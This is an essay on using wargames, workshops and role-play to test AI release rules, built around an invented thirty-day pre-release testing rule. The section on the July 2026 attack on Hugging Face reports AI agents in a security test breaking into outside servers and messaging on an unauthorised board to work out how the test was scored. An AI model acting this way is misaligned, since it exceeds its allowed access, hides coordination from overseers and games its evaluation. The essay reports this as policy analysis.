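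The directive also shows that a cabinet may have to respond to another government as well as to a developer. European officials had a related problem with Mythos. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that American policy was moving towards strategic advantage and pre-release access to models, which left Europe out. Companies could justify restricting access by citing European regulation, and Washington could do so by citing national security. Britain was in a different position because its institute had been set up to test models.

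In the FlowGPT exercise, the ministers' own government had funded the model, and criminals were already misusing it. The scenario gave them a reason to ask how to evaluate a model independently, but a European government may first have to ask how to get access to it. An exercise about a national champion can't reveal much about how a government would negotiate that access.

Intelligence Rising may also understate testing as a response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players rarely made rigorous audits of AI companies a priority, even though deception was common. Real governments may neglect audits too, but the game's limit of two policy actions per turn leaves little room for them. A real administration can send testers to a laboratory and negotiate a treaty in the same week.

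The game is better at showing how governments' attention to AI safety fades. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. A two-hour exercise with a single crisis can't capture this because the crisis stays at the top of the agenda until the session ends. Seeing this shift is valuable when testing a rule that depends on years of inspections, even if players' boredom was partly responsible.

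### Deployers: adopt, delay, patch or switch

Some deployers adopt a new model immediately. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the makers of Devin, an AI system for software development, said they were building Astra into their product on launch day. They said it had improved testing "right out of the box".

One enthusiastic customer on a developer's launch page is weak evidence of how deployers in general respond, because a bank that had decided to wait six months would be unlikely to appear there. But the example is useful for judging how quickly one response can follow another. If deployers get early access and adopt a model on its first day, a regulator who starts asking questions a week later may already have to consider the deployers' customers.

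Price can slow adoption. Engadget reports that developers using OpenAI's programming interface pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At those prices, a task with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that businesses should instead compare the price of a completed task, since a more capable model may need fewer tokens or attempts. A deployer would have to try the model on its own work to find out whether it does.

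Wargames leave out most responses to a model release. In Intelligence Rising, the rules determine how a company's products affect budgets and stability, and there are no separate customers who can refuse to buy. A company team can therefore learn that the government dislikes its product or that a rival has copied it, but not that hospitals consider it too unreliable.

The French cybersecurity agency's exercise did much better. Its participants discussed adoption, patching and switching in practical detail. But the two fictional customers had already adopted the supplier's system, and the script continued whatever the participants recommended. The exercise could collect good advice on patching, but it couldn't show whether a company would disconnect its system while competitors stayed online.

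Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, give deployers a larger role. They drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine what business and civil society can do about the risks of very powerful AI. They suggest that high-risk deployers maintain their own AI risk teams and formal ways to escalate problems. Smaller deployers could start by making a named executive responsible, listing where they use AI, sorting those uses by risk and ensuring that people can override the system.

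These suggestions would affect how quickly a deployer could respond to a release or a ban. After the directive against Anthropic, for example, a company with a list of its AI uses could see at once which services depended on Fable 5, instead of finding out when they stopped working.

Cibralic and colleagues also want major buyers, investors and insurers to consider safety in their decisions. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a hospital that installs a model before it has been independently tested, and enough refusals could persuade the developer to delay its next release. Deployers and their insurers would then influence the developer before a regulator acts, whereas influence usually runs from the developer to them.

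The findings combine exercises, interviews and literature, so readers of the summary can't tell which suggestions came from play. A workshop or an interview is probably enough to learn that an insurer would want independent tests. An exercise would need at least two insurers, a hospital, and consequences for losing the hospital's business to show whether the insurer would still insist on tests after a competitor offered cheaper cover without them.

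## Do exercises foresee what real actors do?

An exercise can mislead even when its players have every option a real company has, because they may choose differently from the company. Checking this requires comparing their choices with real decisions, and AI policy has produced few suitable ones so far. The most direct evidence comes from pay disputes, a takeover battle and a quarrel over a river. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School used these conflicts to compare ways of predicting what opposing parties will do.

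### Role-play against judgement

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) gave all participants the same descriptions of six real conflicts and the same list of possible decisions to choose from. The participants were 290 people with no special knowledge, who simply judged which decision was most likely; 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically; and 933 people, mostly students, who took part in role-plays.

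Each participant received one role, met the other parties and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. That decision counted as the group's forecast. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator, whom the parties had to accept if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Of 22 groups, 18 reached the same kind of agreement as the real parties. The design resembled free-form role-play, but no facilitator decided the consequences of a move.

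On average, the role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the people who used only their judgement. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

Other researchers suggested that some conflicts might suit game theory better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

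| Conflict | Chance | Novices' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Alltel's bid for CenturyTel, a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
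| Managers at British Steel, over investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

These averages come from 354 forecasts by novices, 101 by game theorists, and 105 role-plays. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was correct in three. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be, the median answers put game theorists ahead, at 50% compared with 40% for role-play.

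Expertise in the kind of conflict helped little. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who used no formal method were right about one time in three, compared with 45% for experts who worked from similar past conflicts. *Comment*, a response to Green and Armstrong's work on experts, describes the result as unsurprising because Philip Tetlock had found frequent errors in thousands of forecasts by hundreds of political experts. Tetlock's study is independent evidence for doubting experts, but it doesn't support trusting role-play.

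When groups of novices acted out nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions were correct, compared with 28% for chance. Forecasts were less accurate when people only thought about how each party would see the situation, as people preparing for a negotiation are often advised to do. Green and Armstrong call this "role thinking" and tested it on the same conflicts. In *Role Thinking*, 27 postgraduate students from a naval school made 101 forecasts this way, and 31% were correct. Another 103 second-year university students made 107 forecasts, and 33% were correct.

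A likely explanation is that a person thinking alone has to imagine each offer and each reply. In a role-play, someone else replies, and may do so in a way the first person would never have considered.

### How far to trust these results

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good and ties impossible, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. But Green didn't choose the conflicts at random and acknowledges that they may not be representative. For example, he needed disputes with plenty of available information, which could exclude secretive ones.

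The lists of possible decisions are a bigger weakness. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list after the conflict had ended. Someone who knows the outcome may leave out a decision that seemed plausible at the time. All the methods used the same lists, so this probably affects the ranking of the methods less than the 62% figure. In a real crisis nobody supplies a list, and the parties may choose something no forecaster thought of.

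Some of the "correct" answers were also vague. When Green asked five people to rate how closely the options matched what had happened, most found no perfect match in three of the eight conflicts. One called the official answer in the nurses' dispute "literally correct" but "wishy-washy". The three included the nurses' dispute and the Euphrates dispute, where role-play had its two highest scores. Role-play still did much better than the other methods elsewhere, but a forecast of "a compromise" would be of limited use to a negotiator who needs to know the terms.

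Green's research may also understate how well game theorists can predict. They were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study and apparently built no formal models. The results are useful evidence of what game theorists predict in a short time, but they aren't a full test of game theory.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended Green's work and made a good case that several of its biases favoured the game theorists. But Armstrong was hardly neutral, since 119 of the 158 role-plays in Green's first study came from earlier research by him and his colleagues. He had also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. Green replied to the other commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* and maintained his conclusion.

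Armstrong invited people who believed in game theory to repeat or extend the experiments. Three years later, Green found no comparable research beyond Armstrong's and his own. The two of them also conducted the nine-conflict study of role thinking, so it extends the finding but is not an independent replication.

Armstrong also describes a role-play whose main forecast was wrong. Before a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley, the forecast chance of a cancelled contract was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from role-plays. Both methods rated an agreement as more likely, but the contract was cancelled. The role-plays still gave a much stronger warning, and a sensible negotiator who saw the 42% would have tried to avoid a cancellation.

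### What carries over to AI exercises

The experiments are encouraging for exercises in which opposing teams respond to each other, such as Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's game. They are less encouraging for a workshop in which an official explains how a developer would react to a thirty-day wait. Unless she has worked for that developer, she is doing role thinking, which was barely better than guessing in the experiments.

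RAND's cabinet format is a mixed case because everyone is on the same side. The conflict that Green later dropped had a similar setup. Role-players formed the board of a drug company whose interests conflicted with those of its customers, and nobody played the customers. The role-plays predicted the real board's decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judges and 84% for game theorists. One conflict can't establish much, but it suggests that a group playing a committee might foresee what that committee would do. The same group's opinion of how Beijing would react is still role thinking, since nobody plays Beijing.

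Students did well in these experiments, which should encourage organisers who can't recruit ministers. However, Armstrong (2001) advised in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. A student has a fair idea of what a nurse wants from a pay rise, but probably not of what a safety team will accept after a worrying test result. Also, none of the conflicts involved a technology whose abilities were unknown to the parties. Even if AI exercises reached 62% accuracy, a single run would have an almost two in five chance of being wrong.

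### A pandemic exercise before the pandemic

Crimson Contagion was one of the few large emergency exercises to get a real test within months. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the main part from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many local health departments and hospitals. In the scripted scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the planners forecast 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

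The department finished its after-action report in January 2020, the same month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. It had found that participants were unclear about which federal agency was responsible for what, that the health department's legal powers to lead were inadequate, and that states struggled to request supplies. It also warned that the country couldn't make or import enough protective equipment and other medical supplies during a global outbreak.

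Much of this happened within weeks. Hospitals ran short of masks, states competed for equipment, and in March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating the federal response, replacing the health department. Officials had almost no chance to fix the problems first, so this is a fairly clean comparison.

But most of these findings described weaknesses that already existed in August 2019, and the exercise didn't require anyone to predict an unusual choice. An auditor could have found the mask shortage by comparing the stock with expected demand. The exercise was still valuable because it brought together people who knew different parts of the problem and made the consequences hard to ignore.

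The exercise was a poorer guide to events that depended on the particular virus or on how people behaved over a long period. Its scenario involved influenza, for which laboratories and vaccine makers had established methods. In February 2020, by contrast, the first coronavirus test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and many state laboratories couldn't use them. The main exercise also began with the virus already spreading in the United States, so participants had little reason to rehearse the first weeks, when those tests mattered most. It lasted four days in August, which was too short to show much about how Americans would respond to a year of restrictions.

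For AI policy, the comparison gives more weight to findings such as the one from the FlowGPT sessions that governments lacked a baseline assessment of their exposure to AI-enabled cyberattacks. A government can check today whether it has such an assessment, but it is much less certain whether its ministers would really shut down a national champion.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An exercise can't show how an opponent would behave if the organisers stop the team playing that opponent from acting freely. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, restricted the opposing team in this way in Millennium Challenge 2002. The exercise lasted about three weeks, cost about $250 million, involved more than 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test new methods of warfare, including "effects-based operations", in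 which planners choose actions by predicting their effect on the enemy as a whole system.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a fictional country in the Persian Gulf region. He used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic eavesdropping. After the American side sent an ultimatum, he struck first, attacking the fleet with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, his force sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

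The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later restricted how Van Riper could use his air defences, so that American troops could land as planned. He gave up command of his force in protest. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its report that it had restricted the opposing force's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed an American victory.

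Restoring the ships was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings on a fixed schedule, and ending the exercise after the first battle would have wasted most of their time. The mistake was to treat the rest of the exercise as a test of whether the new methods could beat an enemy. By then Millennium Challenge was scripted. It could still train the troops and reveal communication problems between headquarters, but its result was not evidence of how an enemy would fight.

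No later war repeated the scenario closely enough to prove Van Riper right, and his success in a simulation doesn't mean that a real fleet would have lost so many ships. But the official victory was a poor guide to the value of the methods. In 2008, General James Mattis ordered Joint Forces Command, which he then led, to stop using effects-based operations. Citing Israel's experience in Lebanon in 2006, he argued that militaries had misapplied the idea so badly that it hindered operations.

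An AI exercise could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. If the team playing a rival publishes its model's weights on day 2 of the thirty-day wait, making the wait pointless, the facilitator may want to undo the move so that everyone can practise the remaining 28 days. That is fine as long as the organisers report the move and don't conclude that the rule survived.

### Attribution and the attack on Hugging Face

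The main finding of Robot Insurgency was that a government's response to an AI-enabled attack would depend on who was behind it. An attack in July 2026 allows a partial comparison. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

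Attribution mattered because only the company running the agents could stop them at the source, although Hugging Face could protect its servers without knowing whose agents were attacking. Participants in the exercise had noticed that the government would have little access to information about a hostile AI's behaviour. Smith and colleagues report that it would need this information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. In the real case, a private company identified the attacking agents as its own.

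This supports the exercise's concern about attribution but not its claim that the right responses to different attackers are incompatible. After the Hugging Face attack, no cabinet had to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. Nobody died, and no country lost water or power, so the comparison can't show whether real ministers in a far worse crisis would want what the players wanted.

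The cause was also different. In the script, nobody controlled the agents and they had no known motive, whereas the real agents belonged to a known developer and were taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that some 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Smith and colleagues write that participants considered China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent "or some other source" as suspects. An American company's own test would fit this last category, but the category is broad enough to cover almost any cause.

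One detail of Robot Insurgency closely matches the real attack by coincidence. The second turn takes place about a week after the first and opens with the news that AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified its agents seven days after the real attack ended. No player predicted that interval. The designers needed a gap between two turns, and a week was convenient.

### Intelligence Rising's record on technology

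Intelligence Rising has a longer record to compare with events. In 2024 its designers judged that their 2020 chart of AI advances and the game's fast pace had both held up well. The chart put language and trial-and-error learning in separate lanes, and both proved important. But developers also used trial-and-error learning to train language models, so a strict judge might count the separation as an error.

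The designers were less successful at foreseeing what companies would do, particularly start-ups and open-weight developers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that rehearsing fast progress had not prepared them for their gut reactions when a rapid advance appeared in a product with little warning, although they could then reason about it and change their plans. Even after years of running the game, they often found it hard to accept what continued progress at that pace would mean. Officials who play for an afternoon will probably be surprised too, since even the game's designers were.

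The chart's success shows that the designers understood the technology, but it is little evidence that the players behaved like real governments and companies. The chart covers only the order of AI advances, so a game could get the date of every advance right and still be wrong about who would share, steal or withhold it.

Testing whether players behave like real actors requires findings about what the players did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events across all the games. A researcher could compare this with known thefts, but companies may not notice a theft or may keep it secret, so a low public count wouldn't prove the games wrong. They also report that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it. This is easier to check, although the facilitator's rulings partly determined how much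 a disruption slowed the teams.

### Misleading matches

In the late 1990s, New Zealand divided its state electricity generator into competing companies. Executives at one of these companies, Contact Energy, role-played their rivals' managers to predict how the market would behave. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed. The company suffered for ignoring the results, and one of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

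Green's experiments are much stronger evidence than this story because he counted every role-play, including the 71% that misjudged the Dutch artists. The story may well be true, but people remember a neglected warning much better if it came true, and nobody knows how many other companies role-played a market, got it wrong and never told a researcher.

The same problem arises within a single exercise. If its organisers make 20 independent predictions, each with a one in five chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. On average, four will. Crimson Contagion, for example, imagined an influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. The official count of American COVID-19 deaths passed that figure in May 2021 and kept rising to more than a million. The scenario would have seemed accurate only to someone who stopped counting that month and ignored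 the difference in disease.

Vague predictions make such successes even easier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues all expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years. They may be right, but their prediction would be hard to prove wrong. A prediction is worth checking if it could turn out false, such as "A developer will release a model during a mandatory wait before the end of 2027."

A prediction with a probability is better still, since it allows partial credit. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the cancelled publishing contract, unaided judgement scores (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77 and role-play scores (0.42 − 1)² = 0.34. Role-play did better even though the outcome it rated most likely didn't happen. One contract isn't enough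 to show that the method is generally well calibrated, but a few dozen such forecasts could be.

Exercises can also change the behavior they are meant to predict. Suppose a game shows that developers would avoid the thirty-day rule by moving a model to a subsidiary, and the government closes this loophole before the rule takes effect. If no developer then uses a subsidiary, the prediction was wrong because the government acted on it. An exercise can instead help make its prediction come true. Executives who have watched a simulated rival launch on day 10 may prepare to launch on day 9, and their real rival may notice and do the same. A researcher who later compared the game with events would find a close match, partly because the executives had played it.

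## How would one release rule be tested both ways?

The 30-day rule is invented, and so are the test plans and results used here to examine it. The rule would require a developer to notify the regulator at least 30 days before releasing a model above a cyber-capability threshold, and to let the regulator test the model in the meantime. A model is above the threshold if it can help a novice break into at least 10 of 20 practice networks.

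The closest real arrangement is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework for early government access to powerful models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

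CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders who want to test a release rule therefore have to write many of the details themselves.

### What would count against the rule

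Before anyone plays, the organisers should decide what result would count against the rule, because almost any result can be made to look like a success afterwards. The rule is meant to get dangerous weaknesses repaired before release. In the scripted exercise, 42 groups will play with the rule and 42 without it, the numbers needed to detect a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of groups that repair the model. The result will count against the rule unless at least nine more groups repair the model with the rule than without it.

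If 30% of groups repaired the model with or without the rule, a gap of nine or more in the rule's favour would appear only about 2% of the time. If the rule raised the rate to 60%, the gap would still be smaller than nine about 17% of the time, so a poor result would be evidence against the rule but not proof that it fails.

The workshop will count against the rule if at least two of its three groups conclude that the regulator can't give the developer a test result by day 30. The free-play session will count against it if a developer can follow the rule's wording and still release the model before the regulator learns anything useful.

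### Writing a scenario first

Before inviting anybody, one person can write out how the rule might work. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this for any AI policy proposal. The writer tries to describe a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether any actor is ignoring a chance to get more of what it wants.

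The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. It then noticed that much of the technology needed to verify the pause didn't exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

Another of its examples is laws that make developers liable for harm. In the story, an American company has an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold but may not share its aims, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to resolve the company's choice between losing control and losing its lead. AI Futures Project concedes that liability could still help with other problems and that its method is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. For a smaller measure, it suggests that the author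 add it to the future they already expect. If nothing changes, the author should ask how likely a future is in which the measure would matter.

A one-page scenario for the thirty-day rule might take 12 hours of work, eight by the author and two by each of two critics. It could immediately reveal a gap in the rule, which does not apply if the developer uses its most dangerous model only inside the company and never releases it. The organisers can extend the rule to internal use or, as in this example, accept a narrower purpose.

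Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* is a published example of such a story. It follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through a year under a law based on the advocacy group's August 2026 blueprint. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and federal specialists get 30 days to test it. Unicorn's own tests had placed the model just below a cyber threshold, but the specialists have better tools and find that the model crosses it. Unicorn gets seven days to respond with a plan, and it can't use the model while it strengthens the safeguards. The dispute takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

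The story was written for a different law, but it shows two weaknesses in the thirty-day rule. The law in the story requires Unicorn to submit every new frontier model. Under the thirty-day rule, a developer whose own tests put a model just below the threshold wouldn't have to notify anyone, so the regulator would never use its better tools on that model. And if the regulator needs all 30 days for testing, it would deliver its findings on the day release becomes legal, while the law in the story leaves up to 15 days for repairs.

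The story is much weaker support for the blueprint itself. A vice-president of the group that wrote the blueprint also wrote the story, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls an illustration, not a prediction. In it, no rival launches during the wait, the government has enough specialists, and Unicorn never looks for a way around the law.

Even a more sceptical author has to guess what everyone else would do, and people are poor at this when they think alone. One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that political leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be wrong about them. The project itself warns that describing a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is.

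Trying the rule in several futures is a partial remedy. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* uses five, including a slowdown in AI progress and an arms race between the United States and China. A thirty-day wait might do a developer little harm in a slowdown, while in an arms race ministers might want the model so badly that they exempt it on day 2.

### The scripted version

Each run has 12 players in three teams. Five play the developer's chief executive, head of safety testing, head of security, lawyer and product manager. Four play the regulator's director, lead tester, lawyer and liaison with the national cybersecurity agency. Three play deployers (a hospital, a bank and a software company), and nobody plays the rival.

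A computer assigns each group at random to play with or without the rule. Without it, the developer may notify the regulator but doesn't have to. The briefings for the two versions differ on only one page. The developer's model is called Heron.

| Day | Who receives it | Inject | Decisions to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | "Heron helped a novice break into 12 of 20 practice networks in one test and 9 in another. The filter that should block such requests fails one time in five. A repair would take 25 days. You plan to launch on day 14." | Whether the developer notifies the regulator, what it sends, whether it starts the repair and when it will launch |
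| 10 | Everyone | "A rival has launched a model as capable as Heron. Two of Heron's ten largest customers may switch." | Whether the developer launches, restricts access or waits; whether deployers switch |
| 20 | Everyone | "A newspaper reports that Heron can help a novice break into company networks. The minister wants the regulator's advice today." | What the regulator advises; whether the developer changes its plan; whether deployers use Heron |

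Players spend 15 minutes reading and 30 minutes on each inject. They write private answers before each discussion, and the facilitator relays documents between teams. In the last 15 minutes, the developer records whether it has released Heron, or will release it on day 31, and whether it repaired the filter first.

The exercise takes 2,016 player hours (84 runs × 12 players × 2 hours). That is about 44% more than RAND reported for a year of its exercises, and it doesn't include the time of facilitators and notetakers. The exercise also needs 1,008 different players.

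Suppose 24 of the 42 groups with the rule repair the filter before release, compared with 13 of the 42 without it. The gap of 11 groups, or 26 percentage points, is enough for the rule to pass. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 47 percentage points, so the rule seems to help, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

### The workshop version

The workshop has three four-hour sessions, each with a different group of 15 people who hold the real posts, so it takes 3 × 15 × 4 = 180 participant hours. These participants are harder to recruit, because few people run a regulator's test laboratory or decide when a developer releases a model.

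The facilitator puts a thirty-day calendar on the wall and asks who carries out each step, what they need and how long it takes. The group places a red card wherever a step has no owner, lacks information or takes too long.

A workshop on the American framework would need people from several agencies. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Treasury and CISA join the NSA in designing the access framework, while NIST has a supporting role. The facilitator could ask who would call the developer after a bad test result, and place a red card if two people say they would or nobody does.

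Another likely red card concerns which models the rule covers. This is the first question in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which suggests adding a public screen based on computing power or capability so that developers know when they face a review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can measure different quantities at different times. A company can estimate a model's computing power before training but can't test its cyber skills until the model exists. Someone who plans releases could say whether a late test result would leave enough time to comply.

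In the invented workshop, all three groups put a red card on day 1 because the rule doesn't specify which of Heron's two test results counts. Two groups also find that the regulator's staff can't get secure access to Heron until day 12. A proper test takes 21 days, so the result would arrive on day 33. The third group expects access by day 5 and a result on day 26, because its developer has already agreed on access with the regulator. Two groups therefore miss the deadline, which counts against the rule.

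### Why the two versions disagree

The rule passes the scripted test and fails the workshop because the two examine different things. The script measures whether the rule changes a developer's decision. Fifteen workshop participants can't estimate how often the rule would change a decision, especially if they come from only two or three developers.

The workshop shows whether the regulator can do its part in time. The script doesn't reveal the delay because the developer finds the faulty filter in its own tests and can start the repair without hearing from the regulator. If only the regulator's test could reveal the fault, many more groups might release Heron unrepaired.

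The script could also mislead because the organisers chose a repair time of 25 days, which fits inside the 30-day wait, so a developer that obeys the rule can repair the filter without further delay. With a repair time of 40 days, the rule might make much less difference. Players also lose no real money by waiting, so more of them may obey than real companies would.

A fixed list of options can leave out things governments do. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the export-control directive against Anthropic reportedly came only ten days after the voluntary order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that the order had in practice created involuntary licensing. If the regulator's form offers only "ask for more information", "test" and "object", nobody can record a ban like the export-control directive.

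The workshop could mislead because its participants have interests to protect. A regulator's employee may exaggerate a staff shortage to get a bigger budget, and a developer's employee may describe 30 days as ruinous to get 14. The facilitator should ask how long the last three tests took and request any records. Participants also tend to describe the normal procedure, but in a real emergency the regulator might borrow a secure laboratory from another agency the same day.

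### A developer that wants to defeat the rule

Nobody in the workshop has to look for a way around the rule, and players in the scripted wargame find one only if it occurs to them. In a free-play session, a developer team is assigned to look for one. Five people play the developer, three play the regulator, and a lawyer and an engineer act as judges. The session takes ten people four hours, or 40 participant hours.

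The developer team has to get Heron to customers by day 14 without breaking the rule's wording. It can propose any move, and the regulator team can respond. The lawyer then decides whether the move was legal, and the engineer decides whether the regulator team learned enough to judge the danger before release. If the rule fails, the regulator team rewrites it and the developer team tries again.

A developer could dispute what counts as a release, treat a changed version as a separate model, choose the most favourable measurement, or give access that is complete on paper but of little use. In the invented session, the team relies on Heron's second test, in which the model fell one network short of the threshold. The lawyer accepts this because the rule doesn't say which test counts. The engineer finds that the regulator has learned nothing, so this session also counts against the rule.

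Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes how banks made themselves look safer by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. International rules now limit this by requiring a bank's own risk estimate to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta proposes disclosing both the developer's own figure and a standardised one, so that auditors can see any gap. The thirty-day rule could similarly require a standard test and count the highest result.

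Mehta also warns that developers can plan around a fixed threshold and prefers one that changes with the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a threshold, based on computing power and spending, that a company's own lawyers can apply without discretion. A moving threshold is harder to exploit, but it makes planning harder for an honest developer. The organisers could run the game with each threshold and see whether the developer team still finds a way round the moving one.

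The session can't show how often companies would use such a loophole, but experience with a New York AI policy gives some reason for concern. Companies decided for themselves whether the policy applied to them, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research that found "widespread null compliance".

### What to measure

Judging whether the rule works takes more than one measure. For crisis exercises, Mehta proposes several, including the time needed to assess a report and send it to the right people, the quality of disclosure, and the share of recommended fixes adopted. He also suggests comparing groups that follow his proposed system with groups that respond as they would today. The scripted test uses the same kind of comparison, with repairs before release as its main measure.

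Players in the scripted version can act only when an inject arrives, so organisers can record how many minutes they talk but learn little about how many days a real decision would take. Workshop participants can estimate that from past cases.

A fast decision can also be a bad one. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a tabletop test of three ways to analyse a manipulation campaign. The test would record analysts' speed, the explanations they considered and rejected, and how well their confidence matched the evidence. The regulator team could similarly write down how sure it is that Heron is dangerous and what would change its mind.

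To measure compliance, organisers should separate developers that notify the regulator from those that say the rule doesn't apply to them. Suppose 33 of the 42 groups with the rule notify the regulator and the other nine rely on the second test. A strict reader of the wording could report 100% compliance, but the regulator would have heard from only 79% of developers.

How well information reaches the regulator depends partly on timing, which can be roughly judged against real deadlines. New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from the start of 2027, and California already requires such reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches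 its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. These deadlines concern incidents and imminent dangers, so a routine notice could reasonably take longer.

What the developer sends matters as much as when it sends it. Organisers could give one point each for both test results, the filter's failure rate, the expected repair time and working access to Heron. A developer that sends a positive summary on day 1 with none of these would score zero.

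### Matching questions to methods

| Policy question | Best method to start with | Thirty-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule address the danger? | Scenario scrutiny | It doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally |
| Can staff carry out the process in time? | Workshop with people who hold the real posts | Two groups expect the test result on day 33 |
| Can a company obey the wording and defeat the purpose? | Free play with opposing teams | The developer relies on its lower test result |
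| Does the rule change what groups decide? | Scripted exercise with and without the rule | 24 groups repair the filter with the rule and 13 without it |
| How would a developer and its rival react to each other? | Rule-based wargame with a team for each | The rival might launch earlier because the developer has to wait |
| Do staff know the procedure? | Scripted drill | The developer's staff send the notice to the right office, or don't |
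| Under which combinations of conditions does the rule fail? | Computer model, then human runs of a few cases | The regulator might have too few testers when a rival is close behind |

Choosing the length of the wait takes more than one method. Adding a 14-day version and a 90-day version to the scripted exercise would take another 42 runs, or 1,008 player hours, for each. The workshop can first rule out some lengths with little effort. For example, if proper tests take 21 days, a 14-day wait is too short regardless of what the players would do.

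A sensible order is the scenario (12 hours), then the workshop (180 hours) and the free-play session (40 hours). Afterwards, the organisers might lengthen the wait to 45 days and count the highest result of a standard test. They should then play the revised script with eight groups, which takes 192 player hours and would reveal confusing instructions or an inject that gives away the answer.

All this takes 424 hours, about a fifth of the 2,016 player hours needed for the 84 runs. Had the organisers started with those runs, they would have spent that time testing a rule they were about to change. They should do the full series only if its result could still affect whether the government adopts the revised rule. Otherwise, they can stop after the pilot.
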